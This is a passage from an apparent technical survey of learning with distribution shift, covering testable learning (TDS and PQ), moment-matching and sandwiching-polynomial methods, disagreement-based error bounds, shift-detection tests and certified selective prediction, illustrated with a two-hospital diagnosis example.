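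This would help little if most of A's patients were very close to the boundary. The learner therefore first applies a *Forster transform*, which stretches the space and rescales the points so that they are spread about equally in all directions. A halfspace is still a halfspace afterwards. With 100 measurements per patient, at least one in 400 of the transformed points is 0.05 or more from the boundary, wherever the boundary is. The learner handles these patients, removes them, and transforms the rest again. (If too many points lie in a lower-dimensional part of the space for the transform to work, the learner deals with that part first.) After at most about 1,500 rounds, it has covered all but 2.5% of A's sample. The selector can then be used at any hospital, and every prediction it keeps is correct unless the procedure failed by chance.

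The hardness proof doesn't apply here because it provides no way to answer the learner's queries. It runs the PQ learner on data labelled by a conjunction that nobody has found yet, so if the learner makes up a patient and asks for the label, the answer is unknown. In testable agnostic learning, by contrast, other researchers have shown that queries do not help.

The number of queries is a serious problem for a hospital. With 100 measurements and the constants in the paper, the method could need about two trillion labels. Many queries would also involve combinations of measurements that no real patient has, so a doctor may have no correct answer to give. The method makes more sense when a computer model supplies the labels.

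## Fast tests when the training inputs have a known form

TDS learning of halfspaces is hard for the worst marginals that Hospital A could have, and Klivans and colleagues conclude that efficient TDS learning requires some assumption about A's inputs. Two assumptions are common. In the Gaussian case, each patient has d measurements that, after rescaling, are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. In the uniform case, each patient has d yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, and all combinations are equally likely. Hospital B's patients may still follow any distribution.

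### Comparing averages

The simplest fast learner comes from the 2024 paper in which Klivans and colleagues introduced TDS learning. It codes "sick" as +1 and "healthy" as −1, and it has a parameter k. It takes these steps:

1. List every product of up to 2k measurements, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₃⁴. The averages of these products are called *moments*.
2. Calculate each average over B's X-rays. If any of them differs noticeably from its value at A, reject B.
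3. Otherwise, find the polynomial p of degree k that fits A's labels best, by least squares.
4. Output the sign of p as the predictor, so that a patient is "sick" where p is positive.

With 20 measurements and k = 2, there are 10,626 products of degree at most 4, counting the constant 1, and p has 231 coefficients. With 100 measurements there are 4.6 million products, which a computer can handle easily, unlike the 10²⁷² boundaries in the last section. For d measurements, the number of products grows roughly as d^(2k), so the running time depends mainly on how large k has to be.

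### Why matching averages are enough

If p and q are polynomials of degree k, then (p − q)² is a polynomial of degree 2k, and its average is a weighted sum of moments. For example, if there is one measurement and p − q = a + bx, then

average of (p − q)² = a² + 2ab·(average of x) + b²·(average of x²).

So if B's moments match A's, any two such polynomials are as close on B's patients as on A's. Klivans and colleagues call this a transfer lemma.

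The true rule f jumps from −1 to +1, so it is not a polynomial. A polynomial that approximates f well on A's patients is not enough, because it can fail at another hospital. For example, if there is one measurement and the rule is "sick above 3", the constant polynomial −1 is right about 99.9% of A's patients but wrong about everyone at a hospital where all patients score above 3.

Klivans and colleagues therefore use *sandwiching polynomials*. These are a pair of polynomials with

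p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x)

for every possible input x, and with a small mean squared gap between them at A. For "sick above 3", we can take p_down = −1 and p_up = 2(x/3)⁴ − 1. The inequalities hold at every input, so they hold at every hospital. If many of B's patients scored above 3, the average of p_up would have to be high at B, and so would the average of x⁴, which the learner checks.

Now let g be the mean squared gap at A, and suppose f labels everyone correctly at both hospitals. For the fitted polynomial p, at every input,

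(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)².

Both terms on the right are squares of polynomials, so if the moments match, each term has about the same average at B as at A. At A, the average of (p_up − p_down)² is g. The average of (p − p_down)² is at most 4g, because p fits A's labels at least as well as p_down does, and p_down has a mean squared error of at most g. The average of (p − f)² at B is therefore at most about 10g. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, p differs from f by at least 1, so the predictor errs on at most a fraction of about 10g of B's patients. Guaranteeing an error of at most about 5% this way requires a mean squared gap g of at most 0.5%.

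Some rules need a much higher degree than others. For "sick above 0", both polynomials have to climb from −1 to +1 where A's patients are most common. Approximating halfspaces to within ε on Gaussian inputs requires polynomials of degree on the order of 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 10%, 1/ε² is 100, and a polynomial of that degree in 20 measurements would have about 3 × 10²² products.

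The proven version also compares the averages very precisely. Its theorem assumes enough samples to estimate every moment to within ε/(100·B²·d^(4k)), where B limits the polynomials' coefficients. With 20 measurements, k = 2, ε = 10% and B = 1, this would take more than 10²⁶ X-rays. A looser threshold might work in practice, but the theorem would not cover it.

### Using the predictor's own labels

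The proof uses squares because the absolute difference between two polynomials is not a polynomial. This is a problem for classes where the known sandwiching polynomials have a small average gap (L1 sandwiching) but achieve a small mean squared gap (L2 sandwiching) only when their degree is very high.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed in 2024 that L1 sandwiching is enough. For a given predictor h, their test also compares the averages of h(x) times each product, which are called *Chow parameters*. The share of patients on whom h and f disagree is half of 1 minus the average of h·f, and

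average of h·f ≥ average of h·p_up − average of (p_up − p_down).

Both averages on the right combine quantities that the test has compared. So if the test passes, the disagreement between h and any rule in the class can grow from A to B by at most about the average gap at A, which means disc(h) is small. Computing disc(h) is NP-hard in general, but this test is fast when A's marginal allows sandwiching polynomials of low degree. It avoids the hard problem partly because it may reject a hospital where the averages differ but disc(h) is zero.

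The test works for any predictor h, including a neural network the hospital bought. Suppose the network errs on 5% of A's patients, and the true rule belongs to a class with an average gap of 1%. If B passes, the network errs on at most about 6% of B's patients, plus sampling margins. When no rule is perfect, the method guarantees an error of λ + opt + ε, whereas matching moments alone guarantees only 32λ + ε.

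### Disagreement regions

A faster method is available when A's data determine the true rule almost completely. One example is halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre, with Gaussian inputs. Two such halfspaces disagree on a share of patients equal to the angle between them divided by 180°, so if h errs on 0.5% of A's patients, the true boundary is within 1° of h's.

In the plane, this leaves only two thin wedges in which h could be wrong, one at each end of the line. Klivans and colleagues call the set of inputs on which the remaining candidate rules differ the *disagreement region*. Here it contains about 1.1% of A's patients. The certifier computes the share of B's patients in the region. If that share is 3%, h errs on at most 3% of B's patients, however the other 97% are distributed.

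More measurements require a more accurate boundary. With 100 measurements, an uncertainty of 1° puts 14% of A's patients in the region. To reduce that to 1%, the learner must find the boundary to within about 0.07°, which it can still do in polynomial time. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, the same method gives a PQ learner whose selector rejects exactly the inputs in the region. Unlike Rejectron, this learner can choose its selector before B's X-rays arrive.

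The method fails when the boundary is far from the centre. In the earlier example with 20 measurements, the boundary was √20 (about 4.5) from the centre and A's records gave no information about its direction. Any patient farther out than that could therefore be sick. About 46% of A's own patients are that far out, so the certifier would have to reject even A. Klivans and colleagues show that this method needs exponentially many training examples for general halfspaces.

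### Both methods together

For general halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues combine the two methods, using A's labels to choose between them.

If A's sample contains both labels, the boundary can't be too far out. The learner multiplies each input by its label and averages the results, which gives a direction perpendicular to the boundary. It then picks the position along that direction with the fewest errors and counts how many of B's patients are in the disagreement region.

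If every label is "healthy", the learner predicts "healthy" for everyone. It then has to check that B has few patients far from the centre in any direction, which it can do by comparing moments.

Suppose A has 10,000 records with 20 measurements each, all from healthy patients. With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of A's patients are sick, so the boundary is at least 3.43 from the centre. For Gaussian data, the fourth power of a patient's distance from the centre along any direction averages 3. This average is a combination of the 10,626 moments, so it is also 3 at B if the moments match. A patient beyond the boundary contributes at least 3.43⁴, or about 138, so at most 3/138, or 2.2%, of B's patients can be beyond it, whichever direction it lies in. Using eighth powers would lower this bound to 0.55%, but would require matching 3.1 million moments.

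Smaller errors require higher powers and more records. A degree on the order of log(1/ε) is enough, so the running time is d^(O(log 1/ε)). For ε = 1%, log₂(1/ε) is about 7, while 1/ε² is 10,000.

### Running times

In the table below, O hides constant factors, Õ also hides logarithmic ones, and poly stands for some polynomial. "Perfect rule" means that one rule in the class correctly labels the inputs from both hospitals. A TDS learner that receives fresh inputs from A as its test set is also an ordinary learner, so learning without a shift never takes longer than TDS learning.

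| Class of rules | Inputs at A | Learning with a certificate for B | Learning without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the centre | Gaussian | poly(d/ε) | poly(d/ε) |
| Halfspaces, perfect rule | Gaussian | d^(O(log 1/ε)) | poly(d/ε) |
| Halfspaces, agnostic | Gaussian | d^(Õ(1/ε²)) | d^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces through the centre, perfect rule | Gaussian | (dk/ε)^(O(k)) + d·(k/ε)^(O(k²)) | (dk/ε)^(O(k)) |
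| Intersections of k halfspaces, agnostic, ε = 10% | Gaussian | d^(Õ(k³)) | d^(Õ(log k)) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform | d^(O(log(s/ε))) | No longer |
| Circuits of size s and fixed depth | Uniform | d^(poly(log(s/ε))) | Also quasipolynomial |
| Quadratic rules | Gaussian or uniform | d^(Õ(1/ε⁹)) | No longer |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded | poly(d, 1/ε) | poly(d, 1/ε) |
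| Monotone functions | Uniform | At least 2^(0.04d) examples | 2^(Õ(√d)) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | At least 2^(0.04d) examples | 2^(Õ(√d)) |

The rows on halfspaces, decision trees, monotone functions and convex sets come from the first paper by Klivans and colleagues. The rows on circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) and quadratic rules come from Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

#### Intersections of halfspaces

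An intersection of k halfspaces predicts "sick" if a patient meets all of k linear conditions. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives a learner that nearly matches the running time of ordinary learning when the boundaries pass through the centre. It assumes that at least a fraction ε of A's patients have each label, which the hospital can check. The learner uses A's labels to find a low-dimensional space that approximately contains the directions of all k boundaries. It then makes a short list of rules with low training error, one of which is close to the true rule, and checks that no two of them disagree much on B's patients. If the check passes, any rule on the list is safe to use.

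For general intersections, Chandrasekaran and colleagues separate training from testing. Training takes time polynomial in d but exponential in a polynomial of k/ε. Testing takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, so a hospital with an ordinary computer could test a predictor trained elsewhere. The test only needs to count B's patients who are close to the predictor's boundary or far from the centre, because an accurate predictor can disagree with the true rule only in those two places.

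Because the test checks so little, it is *universal* for a large family of distributions, meaning that it accepts each of them with high probability. A distribution belongs to the family if, along every direction, its average fourth power is below a fixed limit and no narrow interval contains too many patients.

#### Other geometric rules

In March 2026, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan found a general way to build sandwiching polynomials for rules that depend on only k directions in the data (*Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*). They first enlarge the "sick" region slightly and replace the jump at its edge with a slope. The resulting continuous function is never below the true rule and differs from it only in a thin strip, where A has few patients. They approximate this function closely with a polynomial inside a large ball, then add a second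 polynomial that is tiny inside the ball and very large outside it, so that the sum stays above the rule everywhere. They build the lower polynomial in the same way.

For ε = 10%, this gives a degree of Õ(k³) for intersections of k halfspaces, compared with a best earlier bound on the order of k⁶. For arbitrary functions of k halfspaces, the degree falls from exponential in k to Õ(k⁵), and convex sets in k dimensions also get Õ(k⁵). These improvements are asymptotic. If we take the older bound for functions of halfspaces to be 2^k and ignore constants, k⁵ is smaller only once k reaches 23, when the degree is already above six million.

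#### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to networks that output a number instead of a label. Error here is the square root of the mean squared difference between the network's output and the correct number. If the learner accepts, its error at B is at most λ + opt + ε, with λ and opt defined by the same measure.

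These networks are *Lipschitz*, meaning a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. A polynomial can therefore stay close to the network at every input in a ball around the centre, so sandwiching is unnecessary. If A's inputs can fall outside the ball, comparing moments shows whether many of B's patients fall outside it.

If A's inputs all lie within a ball, the learner can also avoid listing the products by using a *kernel*, a formula that gives the same similarity between two patients as comparing all their products one by one. The learner samples patients from both hospitals, builds one feature per sampled patient, and checks that the features vary in nearly the same way at A and B.

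For bounded inputs, the running times match the best known for learning without a shift. Learning a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which switch smoothly between two levels, takes polynomial time. Learning a single ReLU unit, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs or zero if the sum is negative, takes 2^(O(1/ε)) times a polynomial in d. For deeper networks with arbitrary Lipschitz units, the exponent grows as 2^t, where t is the number of layers. All these results treat the sizes of the weights as constants. The learner fits its own polynomial to A's data, so the theorem doesn't certify a network that someone else has trained.

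### Where certifying takes longer than learning

Certifying can be much harder than learning, even with the most convenient inputs at A. For convex sets, as for the monotone functions described earlier, learning is exponential in √d while certifying is exponential in d.

We can see why from the earlier argument about pools of patients. Suppose we draw M patients from A's Gaussian marginal, and Hospital B treats only them, each equally often. In high dimensions, all M patients are at about the same distance from the centre. Unless M is exponential in d, almost no patient lies in the convex region spanned by the others. So if we pick half of the pool at random, some convex set contains that half and none of the other half. We take this set as the sick region. Almost none of A's other patients fall inside it, so A's records are all healthy.

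Until B's sample contains a repeat, which takes on the order of √M patients, the learner must usually accept. But it has no information about which half of the pool is sick, so it can't do much better than random guessing. If M is exponential in d, so is √M. An ordinary learner can succeed here by predicting that everyone is healthy, which is right for nearly all of A's patients.

The bound of 2^(0.04d) examples holds only when d, the number of features, is sufficiently large. The value of 2^(0.04d) is only 16 for 100 features, but about a trillion for 1,000.

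For halfspaces, the obstacle is computing time rather than data. The lower bounds here apply to *statistical-query* algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data. Moment methods and gradient descent are statistical-query algorithms, as Stavropoulos notes, but the elimination method for parities from the last section is not.

Klivans and colleagues proved the first such bounds specific to TDS learning. They show that a statistical-query learner needs time of about d^(log 1/ε) for halfspaces under Gaussian inputs, even when a perfect rule exists, so the combined method is close to the best possible. The bound applies when ε is small enough relative to d. In the proof, B's patients look Gaussian except along one hidden direction, where the low moments all match a Gaussian's but too many patients are far from the centre. A TDS learner for halfspaces would have to detect this,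 because a boundary could lie in that direction. The difficulty disappears for a single halfspace if A has enough patients with each label, but it remains for an intersection of two general halfspaces.

Stavropoulos proved a stronger lower bound of d^(Ω(1/ε)) for agnostic TDS learning of halfspaces under his stricter definition, which uses shift multiaccuracy. Here Ω(1/ε) means at least a constant times 1/ε. If the hospitals are identical, the learner must accept and output a predictor with multiaccuracy error at most ε. An earlier result turns such predictors into an ordinary agnostic learner with excess error on the order of √ε. Agnostic learning with excess error e takes time d^(Ω(1/e²)) in this model, so setting e to √ε gives the new bound.

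The best known algorithm takes d^(Õ(1/ε²)) time. For ε = 10%, the smallest achievable exponent is between the order of 10 and the order of 100. The older definition gives a weaker error guarantee, and the strongest known lower bound under it is still d^(Ω̃(log 1/ε)), so a much faster algorithm may exist for that definition.

When a perfect rule exists, certifying a learner's error after a shift can be easier than agnostic learning with no shift. For halfspaces, certifying takes d^(O(log 1/ε)) time, while agnostic learning takes d^(Ω(1/ε²)). For monotone functions and convex sets, certifying is the harder of the two.

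### Tolerating harmless shifts

A weakness of comparing moments is that a few unusual patients can change them a great deal. Suppose a faulty scanner at B records a value of 100 for one patient in 10,000. The total variation distance from A is only 0.01%, so the fault can add at most that much to the error. But the average fourth power of that measurement rises from 3 to about 10,000, so the learner rejects all of B's patients. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, a test of moments up to degree k can reject hospitals within a distance of ε/d^(O(k)) of A.

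The paper's solution starts from the fact that the proof of soundness doesn't need the averages to match. It only needs upper bounds on the averages of certain squares at B. The paper therefore replaces the comparison with a weaker condition, that no squared polynomial of degree k has an average at B more than a constant factor above its average at A. If B fails the condition, the algorithm removes outliers:

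1. Find the polynomial p whose average square at B is largest relative to A. Only one optimization problem has to be solved for this, and efficient methods exist.
2. Choose a cutoff such that inputs with p² above it are many times as common at B as at A.
3. Remove those inputs and repeat until no polynomial violates the condition.

In the example, the algorithm removes the faulty records and keeps nearly everyone else. It removes few of A's patients because records in each removed region are much more common at B.

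The resulting TDS learner accepts whenever the total variation distance is at most θ, for a θ chosen in advance. If it accepts, its error is at most O(λ) + 2θ + ε. With a perfect rule, θ = 5% and ε = 2%, the bound is 12%. The hospital doesn't need to know that the distance is below 5%, because if B is further away, the learner either rejects or outputs a predictor that still meets the bound, apart from the usual probability of failure. The learner also accepts any hospital where no kind of patient is more than twice as common as at A, even though the total variation distance can then be as high as 50%. This guarantee doesn't cover the children's hospital from the section on definitions, because children are ten times as common there.

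Turning a PQ learner into a TDS learner, as in the last section, can also give tolerance. Suppose the selector rejects at most a share η of A's patients. The hospital then accepts B whenever the observed rejection rate there is at most η + θ, plus a sampling margin, and counts every rejected patient as an error. For halfspaces with a perfect rule and Gaussian inputs, the same paper gives a PQ learner that takes time d^(O(log 1/ε)). If its error, its rejection rate and the sampling margin are each 1%, and θ is 10%, the error bound is 13%. This would cover the over-eighties at Hospital B if A's inputs were Gaussian.

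#### Iterative filtering

The outlier-removal method needs L2 sandwiching. For learning without a shift between hospitals, *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) showed that L1 sandwiching is enough to tolerate small violations of an assumption about A's inputs. Whether L1 sandwiching is also enough for PQ learning remained open until May 2026, when *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* answered the question.

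A selector can't always make the Chow parameters match by removing patients from B. Suppose A's patients have scores spread evenly between −1 and 1, B's have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and h predicts "sick" above 0. A selector that rejects few of A's patients must keep almost all of B's, and h predicts "sick" for all of those but only half of A's. The new algorithm therefore allows B's averages to be larger than A's by a factor on the order of 1/η, where η is the permitted rejection rate at A.

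It looks separately at the patients whom h calls sick and those whom h calls healthy, as Slice-and-Dice does. Within each group, it searches for a polynomial whose average at B is too large. It then rejects the inputs in that group where the polynomial exceeds some cutoff, and repeats the search. The predictor's error on the patients that remain is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of the rule that attains λ.

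For DNF formulas with s conjunctions and uniform inputs, the time for PQ learning at a fixed error and rejection rate falls from d^(Õ(√s)) to d^(O(log² s)), close to the time for ordinary learning. If we ignore hidden factors and use natural logarithms, the new exponent is smaller once s exceeds about 5,500. By the same result, L1 sandwiching is enough for tolerant TDS learning, so classes such as circuits no longer need the higher degree that L2 sandwiching requires.

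### Real data

Researchers have so far presented these algorithms as theorems and pseudocode. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* has no experiments in its main text, and none of the other papers on these algorithms lists an experiment among its main results. By contrast, Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple version of their PQ method on handwritten letters.

Before running one of the algorithms, a hospital would have to decide whether its inputs are close enough to Gaussian. If they aren't, the sandwiching polynomials may have a large gap at A, and matching averages no longer guarantee a small error at B. Klivans and colleagues point out that, for halfspaces through the centre, existing testers can check A's inputs as well as B's and accept a range of bell-shaped distributions, not only the Gaussian.

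## Bounds and alarms for trained neural networks

The guarantees of the last section don't cover a neural network that reads chest X-rays, because the X-rays don't follow a Gaussian distribution and the network is not a halfspace. Methods for such networks still use the idea behind disc(h), which is to look for a rule that agrees with the predictor at Hospital A and disagrees with it at Hospital B. But they find this rule by ordinary training, with no proof that it is the worst one. Some of these methods output a bound on the error at B, and others only raise an alarm.

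### A critic in place of the worst rule

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, calculate a bound in these steps:

1. Run the network on X-rays from both hospitals and record its predictions.
2. Train a second classifier, the *critic*, to make the same predictions as the network at A and different ones at B.
3. On X-rays that played no part in step 2, measure how often the critic disagrees with the network at each hospital.
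4. Add the increase in disagreement from A to B to the network's error on A's held-out labels, and add a sampling margin.

If the network errs on 5% of A's patients, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of patients at A and 14% at B, the bound is 5% + 12% = 17% plus the margin. With n labelled X-rays from A, m unlabelled ones from B and a failure probability of δ, the margin is

√( ln(1/δ) · (2/n + 1/(2m)) ).

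A's X-rays affect the margin more because each one enters the calculation twice, through the network's error and through the critic's disagreement.

The critic is a linear classifier whose inputs are either the features in the network's last layers or the *logits*, the scores the network gives each label before it picks the highest. With two labels, training the critic only requires flipping the network's predictions at B, as in the earlier estimate of disc(h). With a hundred labels, there are 99 ways to disagree with each prediction, and Rosenfeld and Garg point out that a critic can do very well on the loss functions in earlier work while hardly disagreeing with the network. Their own loss compares the critic's score for the network's label with its average score for the others.

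The bound holds provided that the network's true error increases from A to B by no more than the critic's disagreement with the network does. This condition is the reason for the "almost" in the title. It can fail because training missed a better critic, or because no linear critic disagrees with the network as much as the true labels do. It failed for the second reason in the earlier example with metal implants, where no threshold disagreed with the program more at B than at A, yet the program's error rose from 6% to 25%.

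Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the condition is equivalent to the bound, so the theorem gives no reason to believe the bound to someone who doesn't already believe the condition. They defend the condition by arguing that nobody chooses B's true labels to make the network look bad, whereas the critic is trained to do so. This is plausible as a claim about typical hospitals, but soundness requires a guarantee for all of them.

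### How often the bound held

The evidence for the condition is therefore mostly experimental. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on 11 image datasets, including photographs of objects, satellite images and tissue slides, with networks from several training methods and an allowed failure rate of 1%. With a critic that used logits, the bound held in 98.9% of cases and differed from the true error by an average of 15 percentage points. With a critic that used the full features, it always held, but the average gap was 28 points. Part of the gap is the margin for sampling error, which is more than 18 points for the smallest test sets, which had only 68 images.

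The usual alternative is to estimate the error from the network's own confidence. If the network gives its answers an average probability of 90%, the simplest estimate of its error is 10%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proposed a better method, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of A's examples below it equals the network's error on A. The share of B's inputs below the same threshold is the estimated error on B.

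In the same experiments, the threshold method was off by only 6.7 points on average, but its estimate was at least as high as the true error in just 30% of cases. For the simple average, the figure was 12%. An unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time, so both methods systematically underestimated the error. When confidence-based estimates were too low, the average gap was 8 to 12 points, and it grew as the networks got worse. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried correcting the estimates with a shift or scaling factor learned from the other datasets. These corrected estimates still missed their target reliability and were less accurate than the critic's bound.

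The critic's bound held only 75% of the time for networks trained with *domain-adversarial* methods, which penalize a network for having features that distinguish the two hospitals. This makes it hard for a linear critic to agree with the network at A and disagree with it at B, even if the network is often wrong at B. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their condition, so a hospital can at least avoid using the bound for such networks.

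*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025), a successor to this method, gives a tighter but less reliable bound. Mishra and Liu observe that where the two hospitals have similar patients, step 2 trains the critic to agree and disagree with the network on the same kind of X-ray, so the critic disagrees more than it needs to. They therefore train another classifier to tell the hospitals apart, and weight each of B's X-rays by the probability that it came from B. In their tests on image datasets and one collection of online comments, the average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, again without domain-adversarial networks. However, the bound held in 93.4% of cases instead of 98.9%, with the allowed failure rate still at 1%.

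The newer method also assumes that, among inputs common to both hospitals, the network's errors are no more frequent at B than at A. That assumption fails in the earlier example where 4% of B's patients moved to scores between 5 and 5.1. Both hospitals have such patients, but the network's errors on them rise from 1% of all patients at A to 5% at B. The weights would limit the damage here, because such patients are five times as common at B and so keep five sixths of their weight. The newer method gives a better estimate of the error, but the 2023 version is still the safer choice for a certificate.

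### Alarms from disagreement

A hospital may need only a warning when it should stop using the program, not a weekly error bound. A test that compares only inputs would also react to harmless shifts, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, gives the example of handwritten digits with blacked-out corners, which a simple network reads almost perfectly because it learned from images with nothing in the corners.

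Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a practical version of Rejectron, the selector from the section on rejecting inputs, and used it as an alarm. They train a critic to disagree with the network on n new inputs while still fitting the training data. Each new input has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on all n of them counts for less than one more correct answer on the training data. They then train up to four more critics, each concentrating on the new inputs where no earlier critic disagreed with the network. The test statistic is the share of new inputs where at least one critic disagrees with the network.

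A flexible critic trained for long enough will disagree with the model on almost any input, including those from new patients at A. So the researchers repeat the whole procedure 100 times with n fresh inputs from A, and raise the alarm only if the share of disagreements at B is higher than in 95% of these runs. This keeps false alarms at about 5% when B is the same as A, which is the completeness half of TDS learning, but it doesn't limit how often the test misses a real shift. A theorem in the paper shows that enough disagreement on unseen inputs implies a shift, but applying it requires holding out some of B's inputs, and with only ten inputs the researchers preferred to train on all of them.

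Their test also requires the original training data and new training runs at the hospital. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements. In this version, the network's last layer outputs a bell curve for each label's score instead of a single value. The test draws random scores from these curves many times, converts each draw into predictions, and records the highest rate of disagreement with the network's usual predictions.

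The two papers use the same datasets. The heart-disease training records come from Cleveland and Hungary, and the test records come from Switzerland and Long Beach. The tissue slides come from different hospitals, and the photographs come from a later attempt to recreate the CIFAR-10 collection. All three shifts make the networks perform worse, so a higher detection rate is better.

| Test | Heart-disease records (10 / 20 / 50 inputs) | Tissue slides (10 / 20 / 50) | Photographs (10 / 20 / 50) |
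|---|---|---|---|
| Ginsberg and colleagues, share disputed | 24 / 57 / 82% | 97 / 100 / 96% | 37 / 54 / 83% |
| Ginsberg and colleagues, critics' uncertainty | 45 / 88 / 100% | 97 / 100 / 100% | 35 / 56 / 92% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 38 / 25 / 69% | 89 / 93 / 99% | 40 / 45 / 74% |

The second row uses a variant that measures the combined uncertainty of the network and its critics instead of counting disputed inputs. The last row has an advantage because Nguyen and colleagues allowed 10% false alarms, while their figures for the older test match those published at 5%. Even so, the newer test usually detects less, and its results on the heart records varied widely between runs.

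These rates are high for so few inputs, but missing a shift can be serious. In Ginsberg's thesis, a simple network's AUC on the heart records falls from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. With 20 records, the version that counts disputed inputs misses this shift 43% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested their method on a shift that does little harm. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on later records in half-year blocks. Its accuracy hardly changed, and their test raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, accuracy fell and the test raised alarms. They prove guarantees for both kinds of shift, under assumptions about how the data change and how the true labels behave.

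One weakness of the newer test is that it draws the scores separately for each patient, so a draw need not correspond to any single rule. The result mostly reflects the network's uncertainty about each input. If the network were confidently wrong about patients over eighty, the test might not raise an alarm.

### Alarms from confidence

*Coverage-based detection*, introduced in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023), uses the network's confidence directly. The method uses a large sample of A's images to choose ten confidence thresholds and calculate, for each one, a lower bound on the share of A's images with confidence above it. When new images arrive, the method calculates the share above each threshold and raises an alarm if these shares are too far below the bounds.

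Once the thresholds are set, the method needs only ten pairs of numbers, not A's images. A decision takes about half a millisecond, compared with 97 seconds for the best earlier test when A has a million images. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried it on photographs with noise, rotations, deliberate manipulation and other changes. For a standard network, ResNet50, and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test missed 84% of shifts with 10 images, 17% with 50, 10% with 200 and under 1% with 1,000. The lower bounds on coverage are rigorous for A's distribution, but they do not bound the error at B. A network that makes more mistakes at B without becoming less confident will not set off the alarm.

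### Certified selective prediction

After an alarm, a hospital can let the program decide only the cases in which it is most reliable, instead of withdrawing it entirely. A *selective predictor* gives each input a reliability score and refuses inputs that score below a threshold. Unlike the selectors of PQ learning, it can be certified with labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) certifies the predictor's error on the inputs it accepts.

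The certifier starts with a strict threshold and a fresh set of labelled examples. It calculates the exact binomial bound on the error among the served examples and, if the bound is below the target, tries a lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Because the order of the thresholds is fixed in advance, the chance of keeping an unsafe one is at most δ if the labelled examples and the future inputs come from the same distribution.

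Such a certificate can be valid but hard to obtain. Suppose the target error is 10%, the true error is 5% and δ is 5%. Priye and colleagues calculate that 179 served examples give an 80% chance of passing. If the hospital wants separate certificates for fifty groups of patients, all valid at once, each group needs 450 examples. If the true error is 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407.

#### Reweighting and fresh labels

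The researchers tested how a shift affects such certificates using a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. The classifier has to recognise what the user wants, and some requests are out of scope, so the assistant can't handle them. The target was 90% accuracy on served requests.

In one experiment, the share of out-of-scope requests was raised to 30%. With the old threshold, only 75.3% of the predictor's answers were then correct. Reweighting the calibration examples with the true shares restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the predictor answered only 45.5% of requests. When a classifier estimated the weights instead, the predictor answered 68.7% of requests and was right on 86.7% of those, below the target.

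The exact method discards calibration examples until the mixture is right. In the evaluation pool, 6.25% of requests were out of scope. Raising that share to 30% by discarding in-scope requests leaves only about a fifth of the examples. The threshold must also be stricter, because more of the requests that look easy are then out of scope.

Reweighting is also the main idea in *conformal prediction* under covariate shift. A conformal method outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one with, say, 90% probability, if old and new inputs come from the same distribution. Priye and colleagues recount that Tibshirani and others extended this in 2019 to known changes in the input distribution by reweighting the examples. They also cite newer methods, including COIN (2026), which sets thresholds for when a language model should answer a question. They do not rank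 the methods because each has its own form of guarantee.

Reweighting inputs cannot help if the labelling rule changes. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the requests the same but turned some of the classifier's confident, correct answers into errors. When they did this to 5% of such answers, recalibrating on fresh labels from the new distribution brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, but the predictor served only 51.7% of requests. When they did it to 10%, the predictor served no requests in any repetition. The new errors affect even the most confident answers, so no threshold can bring the error safely below 10%.

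#### Why the monitor was slow

The study also tested a monitor meant to detect such changes after deployment. It tracked two signals, labelled 5% of traffic and checked for a change at 40 points. When 2.5% of the confident answers became wrong, it detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Priye and colleagues don't explain the low rate, but a rough calculation suggests why it occurs. The inputs have not changed, so only labels can reveal the problem. If the 2,000 probes are served requests and the monitor labels 5% of them, it has 100 labels. If the change raises the error rate from 5% to 7.5%, the expected number of errors among those labels rises from 5 to 7.5, a difference that chance can easily produce or hide.

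A single test with a 5% false alarm rate would need at least 10 errors to raise an alarm, and would catch the change 22% of the time. The monitor is less likely to catch it at any one check, because it splits its allowance for false alarms among two signals and 40 checks. If the 80 tests share a 5% allowance equally, the last one needs 14 errors and catches the change about 2% of the time. Labelling all 2,000 requests would raise that chance to more than 90%, but few hospitals could afford to label every request.

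### Language models and agents

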